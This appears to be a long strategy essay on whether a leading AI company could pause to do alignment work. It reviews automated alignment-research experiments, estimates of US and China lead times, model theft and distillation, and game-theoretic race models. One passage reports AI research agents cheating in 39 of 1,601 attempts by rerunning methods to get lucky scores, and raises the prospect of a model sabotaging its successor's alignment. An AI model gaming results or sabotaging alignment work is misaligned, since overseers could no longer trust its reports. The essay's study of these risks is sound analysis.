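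*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested AI agents on something closer to everyday safety work. It covered ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt got about half an hour on one chip, and a run could last up to 48 hours. The agents could not see the test questions or copy a stronger model's behaviour, and the researchers threw out methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

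According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers made proposals for. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

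The comparison favors the AIs, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to test and revise it, while the winning AI method was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. On deception, the agents' 85% compares with a human average of 20%, but Anthropic also reports that the best AI method did only 20% better than the best human one. Still, the result shows that a company could hand a lot of well-defined work to AIs now and get through it in days.

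For a leader deciding whether to pause, it matters more whether the fixes hold up in new situations. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most improvements appeared in longer conversations too, where another AI invented new situations to provoke the failure. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging evidence that alignment training can generalise. However, agents that trained against only one benchmark did not find methods that generalised.

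Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a commercial model would normally go through. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by around ten points in half of them, but the tests were too small to rule out chance.

Another experiment more closely resembles the roadmap's handoff, because a weaker AI worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet was only slightly weaker, scoring 156 against 158 on a general capability index, while Greenblatt worries about a much larger difference in capability. The early Opus had also already received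 some alignment training.

A six-month pause allows about seventy consecutive 60-hour runs. A company would probably run out of failures it knew how to measure long before the pause ended. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmark for an AI to work on, and that some harder failures may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, which makes testing for them slow. They therefore expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

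They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agents reran the same method to get a lucky score, and no cheating attempt became a reported result. A model seriously trying to sabotage its successor's alignment would be harder to catch, and people would need to spend some of the pause checking for sabotage.

The same skills also speed up the race. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems from frontier AI research. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so the test measured how well each participant chose them and learned from the results. To reach the same score, the best expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have improved much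 more slowly, with no sign of a recent acceleration. Cotton-Barratt expects very largely the same abilities to automate both empirical alignment research and capabilities research, so a rival that keeps racing could use them to close the gap faster while the leader pauses.

AIs look much weaker at deciding which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced safety researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Almost all the models, including some that did very well on other tests, scored within the range that guessing could explain. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points, so the ranking of the models means little. The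 gap between people and models could also close, since Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions.

The human judges found the task hard too. Baig and colleagues had four researchers score each set of proposals separately, then discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussion, and rose to 68% for judgements they still held strongly afterwards. The 77% applies to a final set restricted to pairs with a clear difference in score. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A company that waits for its pause to have these arguments will use up months of it on them. Many of the arguments do not require a powerful model, so the company could start now.

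## How long are leads in AI, and why do they rarely feel secure?

The best American company is probably no more than a few months ahead of the next one, and the United States is perhaps four to twelve months ahead of China. Amodei's figures from November 2026, quoted by StanislavKrym, fit fairly well with outside testers' measurements. But these are estimates, because nobody can observe a lead directly, and a leader has several reasons to doubt that its lead is as long as it looks.

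### How a gap in scores becomes a gap in months

Testers give many models the same tasks and combine the results into one score per model. They then find when the leader first had a model as good as the follower's newest one. The lag is the time between those two models.

The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, has its own scale, which it builds by estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. On that scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a certain kind of task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91%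 of the time.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, so it was about six months behind. In cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting security holes, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, so there it was only about four months behind.

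The measured lead also depends on how the tester treats the time between releases. Companies release models every few weeks or months, and a follower's model rarely scores exactly the same as one of the leader's. Suppose a leader's January model scores 100 and its July model scores 110, and a rival's October model scores 105. The rival is nine months behind if the tester compares its model with the January model, and three months behind if the tester uses the July model. A straight line between the leader's two scores reaches 105 in April, which makes the lag six months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes these three methods and prefers the straight line.

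Estimates of a lead can depend heavily on which model is used for comparison. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the cyber abilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, fell between those of GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). That is a lag of about eight months measured from GPT-5, or about five measured from Claude Opus 4.5.

Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. A percentage doesn't show how long the follower needs to close the gap. It also depends heavily on the test, since two models that get nearly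 everything right will look almost equal.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how large this effect can be. On one set of high-school competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On a private test that asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. Questions on private tests are also less likely to have ended up in a model's training data. Z.ai reported that its model ranked roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

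### The leads of 2026 and the leads in the plans

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI found in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed models, which a company runs on its own computers. The lag gives a rough idea of how soon a capability will be available to everybody. Epoch AI has measured an average lag of four months since January 2026, or eight points on its index. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a similar finding from AISI that the best recent open models match the cyber abilities of closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap was six to ten months. The gap is still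 somewhat longer for extended attacks on simulated networks.

There are fewer public figures for the gaps between American companies. Anthropic has tested OpenAI's public models on its own version of the Epoch index, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the scores in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Anthropic's best released model had improved by about two points a month since June, so a three-point lead amounts to roughly six weeks. Even that may overstate the lead, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one.

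| Plan | Lead or delay it assumes | Nearest real lead in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's careful company | 6 to 24 months, partly before the system exists | A few months over the next American company |
| Greenblatt's Plan C | 2 to 9 months for one company | A few months over the next American company |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 2 months over China | About 4 to 12 months over China |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | 12 to 36 months for the United States | About 4 to 12 months over China |
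| Greenblatt's Plan A | About 120 months under an agreement | None |

A leading company today is therefore in the lower part of Plan C's range. The American lead over China is longer, but it mostly falls short of what Plan B needs. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a May policy paper, argues that tighter controls on chips and on copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would just put the United States in Plan B's range.

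Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland disagrees, but more about how long the safety work takes than about how long the lead is.

### Unreleased models hide the order

All these measurements use models that outsiders can test, but companies often have better ones internally. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on some of Anthropic's internal models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and noted that companies rarely share such data. He was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published a similar record of OpenAI's models two weeks earlier.

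机器之心 reports from Kaplan's charts that Anthropic had a model in September that scored 181.8. In November, its best internal model scored 186.3, while its strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Anyone who judged the company by its best public model in November was therefore looking at a weaker model than it had two months earlier.

Anthropic's best public model was three points ahead of OpenAI's, which is a lead of about six weeks at two points a month. Its best private model was ten points ahead of OpenAI's public one, or about five months. But OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, and Anthropic did not have an index score for it. Anthropic might have been several months ahead, level, or behind.

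The data both companies published do not settle this. They include pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, where lower is better. OpenAI measured it on its own code, so its numbers are not comparable with Anthropic's. Pretraining loss also does not reflect what a model learns in later training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored worse on Anthropic's index (137 against 149).

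Hidden models also make the gap between the United States and China hard to measure. Private American models make the real gap longer than the public one. But Anthropic notes that Chinese companies seem to be shifting from open releases to keeping their best models proprietary, so tests of open models may underestimate China's progress.

### Theft and distillation

Leads can also disappear without the follower doing any research. A model's weights are stored in files, and a thief who copies them has the leader's model that day. If the thief has enough computers to run the model and keep developing it, a nine-month lead is gone. Anthropic gave better security for its model weights as one of the two main reasons for its six-week delay.

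Distillation is slower and less complete. The follower sends huge numbers of questions to the leader's public model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and of using American models as tools for their own AI research. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, made the same accusation against the Chinese company Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model came out in July 2026. Copying had evidently not closed the whole gap, since *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models in cyber tests.

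Copying shortens leads, but it can also make slowing down less risky for the leader. A follower that gets most of its progress from the leader's models slows down when the leader does, and can't easily overtake it. *America First*, an essay from summer 2026, suggests that slowing American models alone might therefore slow progress everywhere, without any treaty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly argues that a US slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil from, and worse models and algorithms to steal.

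The size of this effect depends on what the follower could do alone, which nobody has measured well. *America First* calls its own argument speculation. It also points out that Chinese companies invented several techniques that American ones now use, which suggests that they would keep making progress even if they had no new models to copy. Theft is worse for a leader that wants to pause, because a capable thief could start from the leader's best model and continue while the leader waited.

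### Methods spread through people and papers

Much of what makes a model good is know-how, which people take with them when they change companies. Amodei relies on this to spread safety practices. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. He also expects rivals to adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

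The same channels carry methods for making models more capable. A researcher who changes jobs remembers which experiments failed, and that saves the new employer months even if the researcher takes no documents. Sometimes a release is enough, as when OpenAI's o1 showed competitors that reasoning models worked. A lead that comes from a good idea may last only until others learn that the idea works. Having more computers should give a longer lead, because a rival still has to buy or build them.

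### Faster progress makes each month worth more

In the plans, a lead is measured in months, but in a conflict or a market the difference in capability is what matters. Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, *L* months behind. If *C*(*t*) is the leader's capability at time *t*, its advantage is *C*(*t*) − *C*(*t* − *L*), or roughly *L* times the current speed of progress. If progress becomes three times as fast and the lead stays at six months, the leader's advantage triples.

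This may already be happening. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The yearly fall went from about 0.022 to about 0.156 on a logarithmic scale, so the gap that a six-month lead represents grew from about 0.011 to about 0.078.

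That probably exaggerates the change in what models can do. According to 机器之心, METR also found that the Epoch index had not sped up nearly as much. Anthropic's own scores show a smaller acceleration. The company gained 10.5 points in the eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and its internal models gained as much in the three months from August to November 2026. The comparison is rough because it mixes release dates with internal ones, and a point at the top of the scale may not mean the same as one lower down.

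Recursive self-improvement would strengthen this effect, because better AI models would speed up the research that produces the next ones. A follower with fewer chips might even fall further behind, measured in months. Anthropic expects this, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find more ways to improve its models.

A leader might feel safer in that position, but it would also have more to lose. A month's pause gave up about 1.3 points of progress at Anthropic's 2024 pace, and would give up 3.5 at its autumn 2026 pace. Misjudging rivals also becomes more serious, because a leader that is wrong by one month about a competitor's progress could face a much stronger system than it expected. Faster progress therefore makes a pause more useful for safety, because more powerful systems arrive sooner, but also harder for the leader to accept.

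### The closest rival sets the pace

An AI developer's lead is its gap over its closest rival. If it is nine months ahead of one company, seven ahead of another and two ahead of a third, its lead is two months. A three-month pause could let the third company overtake it, however far behind the other two are.

Many companies could be the leader's closest rival. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Most of these are well behind at any given time, but the leader has to worry that one of them is doing better than anyone realises.

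Even small doubts about each rival add up. If a leader sees a 10% chance that any particular competitor is secretly within a month of it, the chance that at least one is that close is 27% with three competitors and 72% with twelve. These figures treat the competitors as independent. In reality they share methods and often succeed or fail together, which would lower the totals, but a leader with a dozen rivals still has much more to worry about than a leader with one.

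Slowing down alone is also less attractive when several companies could take over the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company does better by carrying on, although all might prefer that everyone slowed down. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, made much the same point in Axios when he called for companies to coordinate. An agreement with the closest rival would help only until the next one caught up, so any agreement has to include every company near the front.

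### Pressure from shareholders

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The share price depends largely on profits the company has yet to earn, and many investors will expect it to keep its technical lead. Private investors could also put pressure on the company, but they could not sell their shares as easily, and employees and journalists had no daily price to watch. A long pause would now lower the share price if investors thought OpenAI or Google would use the time to win customers.

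Still, going public does not force Anthropic to race. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. Selling shares also raised a great deal of money, and a company with plenty of cash can survive a delay more easily than one that depends on revenue from its next model.

The first evidence is mildly encouraging, since having public shareholders did not keep Anthropic from announcing a six-week training delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay on 30 November, the same month as the flotation. But investors may have seen six weeks as too short to matter. They could react very differently to a six-month pause, especially if a rival released a better model during it.

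### Is the American lead over China growing?

The best reason to expect longer leads is the shortage of advanced chips in China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Chinese factories are far from making up the difference. Anthropic's *2028* cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

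Until recently, Chinese companies could get around part of this shortage by renting chips in other countries. American law restricted the sale of those chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting them elsewhere. Anthropic cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia. In November 2026, the United States began to restrict these rentals.

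A company with fewer chips may also release new models less often, which would lengthen the gap even if each model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose each new model from a Chinese company is six months behind the frontier at release. If the company releases a model every six months, its best model is twelve months behind just before the next release, compared with eighteen months if it releases one every twelve months.

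Limits on distillation would add to the delay. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That would be bad for Chinese companies but not unprecedented, since Epoch AI has measured an average gap of seven months and a maximum of fourteen.

These are mostly predictions, and measurements from earlier in 2026 point the other way. AISI found that the gap between open and closed models in cyber tasks had shrunk since 2025, even though American chip controls were already in force. The gap may have grown again since the summer. Some of the predictions also come from interested parties. Anthropic, for example, competes with Chinese companies and wants stricter controls. But executives at several leading Chinese companies have said they are short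 of chips, which fits the imbalance in supply.

A longer American lead could make a slowdown easier by removing one of the main arguments against it. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that this has already happened, and that American companies worry less about China now that they have made distillation harder. But chip controls don't change the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, since both have access to American chips, so the controls would not give either company more time to slow down on its own.

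### A short lead and an uncertain one

A short lead limits how long the leader can pause, and a leader that is unsure of its lead may not pause at all, even if the lead is in fact long.

Suppose a leader is considering a three-month pause that would lower the risk of an AI takeover by 5 percentage points. It believes the risk will rise by 20 points if a rival overtakes it. Let *q* be the probability that its lead is shorter than three months. The pause lowers the risk on balance only if 20 × *q* is less than 5, so the leader should pause only if *q* is below 25%.

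A leader that knows it is six months ahead has a *q* of zero, so it pauses. Another leader thinks it is equally likely to be twelve months ahead or level with a hidden rival. Its expected lead is also six months, but its *q* is 50%. Pausing would reduce the risk by 5 points but add 10 on average, so it carries on, just as it would if it knew it had no lead. If it was in fact twelve months ahead, it could have paused for three months and still been nine months ahead.

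A leader that knows it is exactly two months ahead can stop for six weeks without being overtaken. That is longer than a second leader dares to stop when its expected lead is six months but uncertain.

All these numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much the leader fears being overtaken. If it thought its closest rival was just as careful, the 20 points might shrink to 4, and it would pause even if it were certain to fall behind. People who run AI companies often trust their competitors less than that. They can also make the opposite mistake and spend a lead they don't have. In the 1940s, some American officials overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb.

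Better information about rivals would help a leader that is further ahead than it fears, but it could have the opposite effect on one that is not. If Anthropic learned that OpenAI's unreleased November model scored 185 on its index, it would know its own best model was only a little over one point ahead. At the speed of progress in 2026, that is a lead of a few weeks at most.

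## What do models of races predict a leader will do?

Most plans for using a lead assume that the leader would be willing to spend it on alignment. A mathematical model of a race can be used to test that assumption. The modeler specifies what each competitor wants and can do, then works out how each would act if it expected the others to pursue their own interests too. The results show which assumptions make a leader slow down, but the percentages are not forecasts, because the models leave out nearly everything about real companies and governments.

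### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents what is probably the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

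A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

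- It can stay behind. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, which gives the follower an expected value of *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *D*. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, so that is what overtaking is worth.

The follower stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, or *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest safety level that does not tempt the follower to overtake, which is *D*/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller.

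With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Overtaking with safety of 0.3 would then be worth 0.3 to the follower, the same as staying behind (0.6 × 0.5). If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, overtaking would be worth 0.4 and staying behind only 0.35, so the follower would overtake.

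Halving the enmity therefore does as much for safety as doubling the lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still win even if its rival takes no precautions. It can go beyond that, up to 0.6, only if the rival would rather lose than take such a risk.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random, with every value from 0 to some maximum equally likely. If the maximum is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

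| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case shown. When everyone's capability is public, the risk rises because the average gap between the best two teams shrinks, from a third with two teams to a sixth with five. The one exception in the paper is a race where teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. An extra team in that race makes it less likely that a weak and therefore reckless team wins.

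Information has a less consistent effect. Ignorance is safest throughout the table, which fits the abstract's warning that danger increases the more teams know. But at the lower level of enmity, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only about themselves, as the paper notes.

A leader that knows only its own capability can't match its safety level to the size of its lead. Suppose there are two teams with enmity of 1, and the leader's capability is 0.9. If the leader doesn't know its rival's capability, its best choice is a safety level of 0.45, half its own capability. If it knew the rival was at 0.6, it would choose only 0.3, and if it knew the rival was at 0.1, it would choose 0.8. So secrecy makes this leader choose more safety when the race is close, but less when it is far ahead.

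### Why this leader spends its lead

In this model, the leader gives up its lead for safety because the lead has no other use. A narrow win is worth the same as an easy one, because the leader earns no extra profit from being further ahead, faces no later race, and doesn't need its lead to defend itself against whoever finishes next. The model therefore assumes that leaders prefer safety to other uses of a lead, so it can't be evidence that they do.

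A small change to the model, letting the leader earn money from whatever part of its lead it keeps, can reverse the prediction. Suppose the leader with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1 earns *v* for each unit it keeps, and collects the money before anyone learns whether the AI is safe. If it spends *s* on precautions, its total is *s* + *v*(0.3 − *s*). If *v* is 0.5, the leader gets 0.3 by spending its whole lead and 0.15 by spending none, so it still spends everything. If *v* is 1.5, it gets 0.3 by spending everything and 0.45 by spending nothing, so it takes no precautions and disaster is certain.

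If the leader could collect the profit only after its AI turned out to be safe, *v* would have to be above about 3.3 for the leader to keep any of its lead, because a disaster would destroy the profit too. AI companies are closer to the case where the profit comes before the outcome is known, since they earn revenue now and the worst dangers lie in the future.

In the original model, even a leader that can use its lead only for safety accepts a 70% chance of disaster when its lead is short and its rival is hostile, so wanting safety does not always keep a leader from taking large risks.

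### Patent races

Economists have studied leaders and followers for much longer, mostly in races for patents, where the first inventor wins nearly everything. Their models leave out the risk of disaster, but they assume that faster research costs more, which gives a leader another reason to slow down.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when such races stay competitive and when one firm ends up alone. In one of its models, two firms must each complete a certain number of steps. In each period, a firm can stop, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. Each firm sees its rival's moves one period late.

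A follower that is two or more steps behind gives up. Even if it took two steps while the leader took one, it would still be behind, and a firm that is behind has an expected profit of zero in this model. Once the follower gives up, the leader slows to the cheaper pace.

Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 5, two steps at once cost 20, and the leader has three steps left. (These numbers are invented, but the behaviour follows from the model.)

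| Follower's position | What the follower does | What the leader does | Leader's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Goes fast | Goes fast | 10 |
| One step behind | Gives up with 78% probability, otherwise goes fast | Goes slowly with 67% probability, otherwise goes fast | 72 |
| Two or more steps behind | Gives up | Goes slowly | 85 |

In this model, a secure leader takes three periods to finish instead of two. It slows down but doesn't pause, and its only aim is to save money. A leader that also cared about safety would have time for it.

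The slowdown depends on the follower giving up. A company in second place in AI can still sell its models, so it has a reason to continue that a loser in a patent race does not. Followers also keep going if they have a chance to leapfrog the leader. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, this can happen if a lucky breakthrough carries the follower into the next stage of the research, or if the follower catches up before the leader notices. As the delay in seeing each other's progress shrinks towards zero, even a tiny lead becomes enough to make the follower quit. AI companies hide their best models from one another, so by this reasoning followers should be slow to give up.

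In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached a similar result for a race without uncertainty. The eventual winner in their model often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and otherwise competition affects it only in the first stage.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), their later paper, models competitors who can't be sure how much progress their efforts will bring, which makes the leader less relaxed. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when the gap is small. A longer lead therefore still lets the leader ease off, but its lead should tend to grow because it still works harder than its rival. This is close to the opposite of spending a lead, which requires the leader to do less capability work than the follower.

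### Races in the laboratory

Zizzo tested the 1987 theory in an experiment, *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), and found only limited support for it. Participants competed in a patent race with several stages, in which the results of investment were uncertain and players could change their investment as they went. Tied players invested more near the end of the race, but players in general also tended to invest more as they progressed. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and a growing gap did not turn the race into a monopoly.

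A more recent experiment, Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), came closer to the 1983 model. It paired anonymous players at random, and each player played ten races in a session. Some pairs started level and others started with one player ahead. In each round, players chose no effort, low effort or high effort. If both invested, each gained an extra point of knowledge, to represent what firms learn from each other's research.

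Players who were level made the most effort, leaders made less and followers made the least. This roughly matches the theory, and players came closer to it with practice. But they wasted money in races with unequal starts, where in theory the follower should quit at once. Learning from a rival in one round made players invest significantly more in the next. If companies behave the same way, ideas that spread between them would keep followers in the race.

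Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo, who let players choose whether to do their research together. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart. But players stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. An agreement to go slowly could break down in the same way if companies came to believe they were close to a decisive system.

None of these players could cause an accident. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave players a choice that could cause one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, paired participants chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

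Unsafe choices also increased a player's chance of a costly setback if the player won or tied. This risk was proportional to the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30% risk.

The experiment did not support the researchers' preregistered predictions. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60%, and personal attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 participants, and the clearest was imitation. In their fullest analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

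When both players had just chosen Safe, a player was less likely to switch to Unsafe when further ahead and more likely to when behind. This is weak evidence that a lead makes people more careful, because the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The effect also did not appear among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. If anything, being ahead made them slightly more likely to choose it again. A company that got ahead by taking risks may therefore not become careful once it leads.

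The setback in this game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt the other players too. A shared disaster could make people more careful, because their opponent's choices would also endanger them, or less careful, because their own caution would no longer keep them safe.

### When one side's mistake harms everyone

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state competing with another would use a new technology that endangers both, before learning how to make it safer. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or if the follower is not very capable, the follower doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. A very hostile and capable follower may use it even while it is behind.

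A leader that pauses to make its own system safe also lets its rival catch up, perhaps to the point where the rival is willing to use an unsafe system. That is another reason for the leader to end its pause with some of its lead left, as Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap recommends.

The leader may be able to trade some of its discoveries for the follower's agreement to give up another kind of technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies such a deal, which needs no outside enforcer because both sides gain more by keeping to it. If being first is very valuable, though, the deal works only when the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large.

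Information about the gap can make the leader more or less careful. *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) notes that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while a state that learns it is far behind may give up the prize, which lowers the risk. In the paper's own model, states that see each other's capability compete less if they are far apart and cut safety drastically if they are close.

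On balance, they find public information safer than private information unless the race is very "decisive", meaning that a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is an extreme case, because the team with the higher score always wins. That probably explains much of the disagreement about secrecy. For AI companies, the value of openness therefore depends on whether a lead of a few weeks would make a company much more likely to win.

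*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and existential risk rises. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. They would all be better off if nobody reached it, but no firm can gain by holding back alone.

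*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that if the winner takes almost everything, racing is the only rational strategy, even when it risks human extinction. It argues that checks on AGI research would slow development but make the race less stable near its end, when one side might break out and finish. The paper recommends making developers legally liable for harm, since a leader cannot rule out a failure that people would survive and could sue over.

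That result depends heavily on second place being worth little. A company that expected to keep a good business after losing the lead would have much less to fear from a pause.

### Would the rival stop too?

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said that he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and tries to explain why such an agreement is hard to reach.

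In this model, two firms advance together until one of them stops for good. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. Every advance of the frontier also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk disappears only once both have stopped. If the danger is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues whatever the other does. If the danger is high, each firm prefers to stop if the other also stops.

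When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends at a predictable point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and, as the only firm still racing, will prefer to stop too. But this point can be further along than a firm without serious competition would go. With one set of numbers from the paper, competing firms can develop the technology to 3.5 units, while a firm whose rival made no progress would stop at about 1.9.

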